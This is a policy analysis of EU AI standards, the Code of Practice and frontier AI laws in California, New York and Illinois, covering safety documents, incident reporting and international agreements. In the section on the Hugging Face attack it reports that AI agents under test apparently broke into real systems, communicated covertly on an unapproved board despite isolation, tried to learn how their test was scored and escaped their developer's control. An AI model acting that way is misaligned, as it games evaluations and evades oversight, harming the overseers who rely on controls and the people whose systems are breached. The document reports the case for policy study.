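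CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and if the enquiry on a draft succeeded, the organisations would publish it without a formal vote. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The catalogue now lists January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, and May 2027 for the one on logging and oversight.

Skipping the vote saves time but sacrifices some quality. If a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version may therefore be published with a mistake that a national body has already found. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, but this would cause further delay. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional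 and temporary.

Delays in standards have already affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason complying with the Act was harder than expected. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

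### Technical details and political choices

Critics of the system object that people nobody elected are deciding how much protection citizens get. The draft on risk management partly supports this objection, because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. The provider of the recruitment program would itself decide, within the limits of the Act, how many wrongful rejections are too many.

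There are practical reasons to leave this decision to the company. No single number could suit both a recruitment program and a system that controls a power grid, and the draft includes an annex on fundamental rights to guide providers. But it is also a political choice that favours the company, which would have to pay for a stricter limit.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the critics' case by ruling in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission argues that these rulings apply only to standards it has already cited. In its view, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the court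 has not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission's main reply to critics is that elected lawmakers set the requirements and standards only fill in the details. The Commission checks the resulting standards, the Parliament and member states can object, and anyone can comment during the enquiry. It also argues that people who build AI need to help write the standards. If JTC 21 had the same conflict-of-interest rules as the Commission's own expert groups, AI companies could not take part.

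These safeguards give the EU considerable control over the finished standard but do little to make the drafting more open. Someone who comments during the enquiry cannot see which company proposed a clause, and a formal objection is possible only after the standard has been cited. The argument about conflicts of interest is also no reason to refuse the more modest request to publish the experts' affiliations, since publishing them would not exclude anybody.

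On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not legally binding. Transparency would matter more if the Commission asked for a standard on general-purpose models, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who know how to test them.

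## Safety documents and incident reports under several laws

Without a standard for general-purpose models, developers show that they manage the models' risks mostly by describing those risks in writing. The EU and California already require such documents. New York will require them from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028, and the G7 has a voluntary version. In all of them, the developer describes which dangers it looked for and what it did about them. The versions differ in who may read the documents and which accidents the developer has to report.

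### The EU's two documents

Under the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a company writes a general framework for managing systemic risk and a model report on each model. The chapter, as published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires the framework to divide the main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. For cyberattacks, the first tier might be a model that can find simple flaws in small programs, and the second a model that can break into a well-defended network without help.

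The framework then states which safeguards the company needs at each tier, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, send the AI Office the full text within five business days and review it at least once a year.

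The model report is much more detailed. In it, the company explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations and explains how it scored them. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

For each evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of what the testers put in and what the model produced. These can expose a questionable scoring method. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the company counts the refusals as successes. The chance that five random samples contain no refusal is about:

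0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

An official who reads the samples would therefore see at least one refusal about 92% of the time. Five samples are much less useful for finding rare problems. If the scoring went wrong on two tasks in a hundred, the official would miss it about 90% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The office receives the model report by the day the model goes on the market, but does not have to approve it. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. Until then the office has an interim version, which must give the company's reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results behind them. The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

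The AI Office is supposed to get the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require redactions. This exception could matter for American developers because, after the US order of June 2026, the US government could plausibly object to a European authority reading exactly how an American model finds security flaws.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company may skip these tests if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company may also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It shows this partly by comparing the models' benchmark scores.

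*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, which suggest that a company that has not signed the Code compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Such a company may also face more requests for information. The two documents are therefore a standard of comparison even for Meta, which never promised to write them.

### California, New York and Illinois

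California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model with 200 billion parameters described earlier, which is just above the EU's threshold, would need more than eight times as much training to come under the Californian law:

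10^26 / (1.2 × 10^25) ≈ 8.3

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on its publication, they warned that the EU's threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or also consider other measures. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and, where this suits the state law's purposes, align with US federal law. The state law does not mention other countries' laws.

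A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. With each new frontier model, it also publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

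California's Office of Emergency Services receives little beyond these public documents, and nothing as detailed as the EU's model report. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The EU's model report is due only when a model goes on the market, so California may be the first to learn of a risky model that a company keeps in-house.

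SB 53 also binds large developers to their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is far less than the €600 million EU fine in the earlier example, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, whereas the Code asks for measurable tiers.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected it to require more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53. After New York amended the law, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, receive their summaries on internal use every three months.

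RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no explicit limit of this kind, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The difference is probably small in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws in all three states reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there. On this reading, a Chinese or French company would also have to comply.

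Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's own law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is largely modelled on the other two. The law takes effect in January 2027, and from then large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports start a year later.

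The main novelty in Illinois is an annual independent audit of each large developer from 1 January 2028. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final California law has no such requirement. Illinois will need qualified auditors two years earlier than the California draft would have.

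The auditor must know about frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the audit covers the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

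An audit of this kind checks whether the company does what the law and its own framework require, whereas the outside evaluation in the EU's Code tests what the model can do. A company could pass the audit by fully following an undemanding framework. But the audit could also reveal problems the evaluator would miss, such as managers releasing a model before the required review was complete.

### The G7's voluntary code

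The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven broad actions, such as testing models before release, publishing reports on what they can do and sharing information about incidents. It has no compute threshold, so a small company or a university can take part.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a seven-part questionnaire on subjects ranging from risk evaluation and information security to the labelling of AI-generated content. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questionnaire is useful for companies in countries without a law of their own. But because the answers are voluntary and public, a company has little reason to report a problem that would embarrass it.

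| Regime | Who is covered | What the developer publishes | What goes to the authority | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports, in confidence | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
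| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most document duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework and transparency reports | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California, for models with a link to the state | Same as California | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | None required |
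| Illinois, SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Developers of frontier models; most document duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Disclosure statement and the redacted audit report | Annual independent audit |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Any developer of advanced AI that volunteers | Answers to the OECD's questionnaire | Nothing | None |

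### How much one file can cover

A developer could write most of the factual material once, because every regime requires information on what the model is for, how the company tested it, which safeguards it has and who is responsible for them. SB 53 makes reuse easy by allowing the transparency report to be part of a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model. The ten topics of the Californian framework also overlap heavily with the Code.

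It is easier to shorten the EU documents for California than to expand the Californian report for the EU. The Code calls for a public summary that omits trade secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards, and this summary could supply much of the Californian transparency report. A company that started with the Californian report would still have to add the full evaluation results, random samples, forecasts and detailed justification.

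Some parts cannot be shared because the laws cover different dangers. Both the Code and SB 53 cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election. SB 53 does not list manipulation, but it covers models that act without human supervision in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

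A company may reach different conclusions about the same danger under the two laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a company finds that criminals could use its model to shut down a hospital group's computers, with likely damage of $200 million and no injuries. That is a fifth of California's threshold, so the company could leave the finding out of its Californian assessment. Under the Code, it would have to compare the same finding with its own risk tiers and might have to hold the model back. The company could use the same test report for both laws, but it would need to write a separate assessment for each.

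Confidentiality is another reason to keep separate files. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep a model report confidential, but the same report might not be protected if the company volunteered it to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from employees from the state's public records law, but it does not mention reports written for a foreign regulator. The company might also hesitate to publish its full EU framework in California, because it could then be sued there for breaking any promise in the framework.

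In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposes a common summary for every model report. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough for its own purposes. He expects that without a common structure, every jurisdiction would design its own template and companies would prepare five sets of documents instead of one.

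The proposal would make the regimes more interoperable, but it would not help with the Illinois audit or California's summaries on internal use, which are about the company more than the model. The proposal also depends on the foreign regulator getting the summary. Under the Code, the company may remove sensitive details before publishing anything.

### What counts as an incident

The documents above describe what a company expects to happen. Incident reports tell the authorities what did happen, and here the laws differ more.

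The Code sets four deadlines, which run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

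A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

The Code sets precise deadlines for reporting serious incidents but does not define the term, and the AI Act's definitions prevail. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks. The five-day deadline may therefore apply only if the attack also causes one of the listed harms,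 or the Code may require more than the Act's definition does. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* includes the criteria for reporting among the questions that the Code leaves open. Christoph likewise notes that the Commission has published a template for the reports without fully specifying what belongs in one.

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and recognises four kinds:

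- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

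Each definition covers incidents that the other does not. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the Code calls for a report within five days, but the theft alone meets none of California's criteria. The same is true if a chatbot contributes to a single user's death while working as its developer intended. If a model hides its actions from its developer and the engineers notice before any harm occurs, California's deadline can apply. Under the Code, this would probably count as a near miss, which may require the company to update its model report but does not require an incident report.

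New York defines an incident much as California does, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report one. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same deadline for Illinois, which also requires developers to warn the police or another safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

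The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the law, gives January 2028 as the start for transparency reports and audits only. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reports in a list of duties that begins with the same date. A cautious developer will be ready to report from January 2027.

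| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
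| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for urgent cases, an appropriate safety authority |
| OECD incident framework | Harm from any AI system, or an event that could plausibly have led to harm | None | None specified |

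The OECD's common reporting framework, also published in February 2025, addresses the differences in form. Its 29 criteria include when the event happened, who suffered harm, how serious it was and what kind of model was involved. Governments and companies can use them for their own reports. The framework distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly cause it. It therefore covers near misses, which the EU's reporting duty does not. According to Christoph, the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports is meant to align with this framework.

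A common form would save some work. California's reporting form covers only four things: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could copy the first two from its EU report. It would have to write the reasons separately for each law, because an event can be reportable under EU law but not under California's.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules on incident reports that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those rules instead, and does so, counts as complying with California's, even if the federal rules don't require a report to the state. SB 53 offers no such equivalence for EU rules, so a developer must still report a qualifying incident to California even if it has sent the AI Office a thorough report.

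All these duties depend on the developer noticing the incident and classifying it correctly, so the laws also provide for reports from other people. Members of the public can report incidents to California's office, and signatories of the Code must tell users and business customers where to report them. The AI Office and California's attorney general also accept reports from employees.

### The attack on Hugging Face

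The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the definitions and deadlines apply to a real case. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If 20 July is the day on which OpenAI had enough information, the deadlines would be:

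| Rule | Last day for the first report |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| Code of Practice, harm to property or fundamental rights | 4 August |
| California, SB 53 | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws applied | 23 July |

These dates would be earlier if the company had suspected earlier that its model was involved. The Code counts from a reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement, while SB 53 counts from the discovery of the incident. The New York and Illinois deadlines are hypothetical because neither law was in force. The governor of Illinois had signed his state's law five days before the attack began.

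In the EU, it is uncertain whether the attack was a serious incident as the Act defines it. If it was, the five-day category seems to fit best, because it mentions cyberattacks. Whether it qualifies depends on how much it harmed property or people's rights, and a court might also ask whether a group of agents under test counts as an "AI system" under the definition. The disputed exemption for testing before release adds to the doubt. The Code expects companies to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that its drafters wanted reporting to begin before the sale.

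The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the five-day deadline but before the fifteen-day one. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, according to Virkkunen.

California's SB 53 is harder to apply. The attack was a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, one of the dangers the law lists. But it would count as an actual catastrophe only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, and the published accounts describe nothing on that scale. The agents also escaped OpenAI's control, but SB 53 treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

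The remaining possibility is deception. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. An investigator could argue that the agents were getting around OpenAI's controls. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" would probably not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skills.

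OpenAI could reply that breaking through a technical barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". The behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the model would have to be trained with more than 10^26 operations. If any of these conditions is missing, the event that led to the AI Act's first big enforcement case was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. California only encourages developers to report events involving models below its threshold.

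By early December 2026, no authority had found OpenAI in breach of its reporting duties. The attack would have been much easier to classify under the OECD's framework, as either an incident or, if it caused no harm of the relevant kind, a hazard. The same form would have served for both, though filing it would have been voluntary.

### The Medicare case

A case in Australia shows how slowly information can travel when there is no channel between countries. It concerned access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learnt of it from a warning in September, at least 63 days later (counting from 30 June to 1 September). This is more than four times the longest deadline for a first report in Europe or California, although those deadlines run from the developer's discovery and not from the event.

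The laws in Europe and the United States would not have closed this gap. If a developer told California about a similar case, the state could pass the report to its own legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. The federal government could warn Australia, but the law does not require it to. Under the 24-hour rule, reports go to any "appropriate" authority, which might include a foreign one. But the rule applies only if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and a leak of health records would rarely meet that condition.

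If the AI Office received a report, it could probably warn Australia, but Article 78 would stop it from sharing confidential details without a suitable arrangement. Australia's membership in the Network would not be enough, because the Network has no procedure for incidents.

It is also doubtful whether the developer would have to report such a case. The EU's definition protects fundamental rights under EU law, which an Australian patient in Australia may not be able to rely on. California's law covers injuries, very large losses or a model that deceives its developer. Someone could therefore use a model to read the health records of thousands of Australians without clearly triggering a report under either law. The Code's cybersecurity category comes closest to covering this case, since it does not depend on where the victims live, but the developer would send that report to Brussels.

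The OECD's framework would at least give Australian officials a report in a form they could use immediately. They would get it in June instead of September only if someone had a duty to send it to them.

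## Agreements between governments

Governments could create such a duty by agreement. The EU has joined many statements and arrangements that mention AI, but most commit the parties only to holding talks, doing joint research or supporting a principle. A few give specific work to a named body. The Council of Europe's convention on AI goes furthest because it is a treaty, but by March 2026 none of its signatories had ratified it.

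### Bilateral arrangements

The EU's most ambitious bilateral forum was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where commissioners and senior American officials met from 2021. In December 2022 they adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI. Its three aims were to agree on terminology, work together on technical standards and track AI risks. The two sides produced a list of 65 terms in May 2023 and revised it in April 2024.

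The list was modestly useful because an American official reading a European test report needs to know what its writers mean by a word such as "robustness". But it did not change any legal definitions or prevent the EU and California from defining a reportable incident differently.

When the Council met in Leuven in April 2024, the AI Office and the US institute also agreed to start a dialogue on benchmarks and risks. This was the last ministerial meeting before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Council's AI work then lapsed. The work was not based on a treaty, so a change in US priorities was enough to end it. The AI Office and its American counterpart are both still members of the Network.

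The EU chose a narrower form of cooperation with Singapore. In November 2024 the Commission's services and Singapore's digital ministry signed an administrative arrangement, which is a working agreement between departments. Neither side can enforce it in court. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute are to exchange information on general-purpose models, test them jointly, develop tools and benchmarks, and work together on standards and research.

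The announcement covers much of what the AI Office might want from a foreign institute, but it does not mention protecting confidential information or accepting each other's results. It is hard to say what the arrangement has delivered. The Network's 2025 exercises are the clearest example of the two bodies testing models in the same programme, but both would probably have taken part without the arrangement.

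Japan, South Korea and Canada each have a digital partnership with the EU, a broad programme that also covers subjects such as chips or supercomputers. The Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*, last reviewed in August 2026, gives the main steps on AI:

| Partner | Early step | Latest bilateral step on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Digital partnership, May 2022 | July 2023: leaders encouraged international discussion of AI governance |
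| South Korea | Digital partnership, November 2022 | June 2026: leaders agreed to conclude a Cooperation Arrangement on AI |
| Canada | Digital partnership, November 2023 | June 2025: leaders promised to link supercomputers and work to align rules and standards |
| India | Talks on a joint AI task force, May 2021 | January 2026: leaders agreed to collaborate on AI, including joint research |
| UK | None listed | None listed |

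These entries record promises, and none mentions a joint test of a model or a document that both sides accept. Three and a half years after forming a partnership, South Korea and the EU agreed to conclude another arrangement. The Canadian promise is the most relevant to regulation. If both sides kept it, they could, for example, ask companies to summarise their evaluations in the same format.

The empty row for the UK is striking because the UK institute has some of the experience that the AI Office lacks. The two bodies work together in the Network, and British experts help to write European standards through CEN and CENELEC. But no published agreement entitles the AI Office to see the results when the UK institute tests an unreleased model.

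In May 2026, Armenia's leaders agreed with the EU to explore cooperation "aligned with the EU's AI act", going further than most other leaders. Armenia hopes to join the EU's digital single market, so it has a reason to follow the EU's rules. A country with leading AI companies has much less to gain from following them.

### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, count the EU and 18 countries among the signatories, including the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Japan. The United States signed too, under the Biden administration.

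A government that signs the treaty says that it intends to join. The treaty binds it only after it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

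The Commission signed the convention for the EU on the day it opened for signature and intends to carry it out mainly through the AI Act. Before the EU can become a party, the European Parliament must consent and the member states must approve the decision in the Council. EU countries would still apply EU rules among themselves, so the convention would matter most for their relations with countries outside the EU.

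The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly or to address the risks by other measures. A police force that uses AI to identify suspects would therefore be covered in every country that joined, while the rules for a company selling a chatbot could differ between countries.

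The convention's most relevant clause for general-purpose models commits parties to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that appear during research, but only "as appropriate". The convention sets no deadline for warning another country about an incident. As Golpayegani and colleagues note, it also avoids technical detail. It contains no compute threshold or test for dangerous capabilities, so its entry into force would not settle how the AI Office and a foreign institute should evaluate a model.

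### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits initially focused more on the most capable models. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, nearly 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm through misuse or loss of control. They also agreed to support a network of scientists following the field, according to The Logic. The summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition came out in January 2025.

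In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks, and the EU and ten countries founded what became the Network. Governments also promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to aim for proposals before the next summit, in France (quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*). One such threshold might be the point at which a model can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous virus.

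The governments missed that date. Transformer found no mention of thresholds in a late January 2025 draft of the Paris statement, and the February summit did not set any. The final text prioritises the public interest and narrowing digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to the adoption of AI, which the organisers had signalled by renaming the event an "action" summit.

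The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, India and the EU among those that signed the statement in Paris. The United States and the UK, whose institutes had done much of the early testing, did not sign. A British spokesperson quoted by TVC News said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

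India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments had hoped in Seoul to agree on common risk thresholds. Work on thresholds has continued elsewhere. The EU's Code of Practice now requires companies to define risk tiers for their own models, but two companies can still set different thresholds.

### The United Nations

The UN can bring in nearly every country, but so far only with non-binding texts. Its culture and science agency, UNESCO, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and Golpayegani and colleagues report that 193 countries support it. They studied 13 documents on AI from international bodies, more than half of them from the EU. Most were guidelines or recommendations, and the AI Act was the only regulation.

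In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

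The panel had published its first thematic brief by September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and invited outside experts, including people from frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute. The panel's work might help a country without its own safety institute judge the risks of a new model. But the panel cannot demand access to a model, and the Dialogue cannot require anyone to act on the panel's findings.

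António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that international rules on AI should be as ambitious as the EU's AI Act. A year later, a group of governments made a more specific request.

### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The reason they gave was that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

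- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

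News reports gave different numbers of signatories, partly because they counted different things. The official list had 22 names at the launch. Two of them were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, so there were 20 countries:

22 − 1 − 1 = 20

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also puts the number of countries at 20. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The call is open to more leaders, so the number can still rise.

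Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. France was not on the list at the launch. The list also did not include the United States and China, which host some of the most advanced developers, or the UK, which has experience of testing unreleased models. Five of the Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

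Von der Leyen's signature carries political weight but gives the AI Office no new powers. Much of the first request is already in EU law or the Code of Practice. To meet it in full, the EU would have to make independent testing compulsory for every systemic-risk model and remove the exceptions in the Code.

The second request is harder because the Commission would have to share incident reports with other governments. If those reports contain company secrets, the Commission would first need the confidentiality arrangements that Article 78 requires, but it can negotiate these without waiting for a new UN institution.

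The third request is cautious because it asks states only to "explore" an institution, which they can do even if they then decide against it. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds at which states should meet (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also has no deadline or sanctions. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Guterres welcomed the initiative.

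*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, notes that the signatories also avoided asking companies to slow down, although several technology executives had called for this earlier in the month. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country wanted to use AI but that safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Leaving out a slowdown probably made the text easier to sign for countries that want to use AI.

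Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the initiative could distract from enforcement. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him as saying that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

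He has a point about speed, since the governments that promised thresholds in Seoul did not deliver them. But the EU cannot do everything he wants under the AI Act. The Act has no prison sentences, it caps fines at 3% of turnover for all but the smaller providers of general-purpose models, and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents during testing. A government can also take both approaches. Von der Leyen signed the call while the AI Office was collecting answers to its first requests for information.

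### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, at the Élysée Palace and by video, to discuss the safety of advanced models. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September text, it has companies among its signatories.

Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the list of signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office. The list has the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) but not the EU. The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

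Some confusion arose because attending the meeting did not mean signing the text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) names the leaders of Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with the US treasury secretary, but none of their countries signed. It also mentions executives from seven companies, while ten companies signed. The launch lists of the two calls compare as follows:

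| Government or company | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Its president signed | Not on the list |
| France | Not on the list | Signed |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
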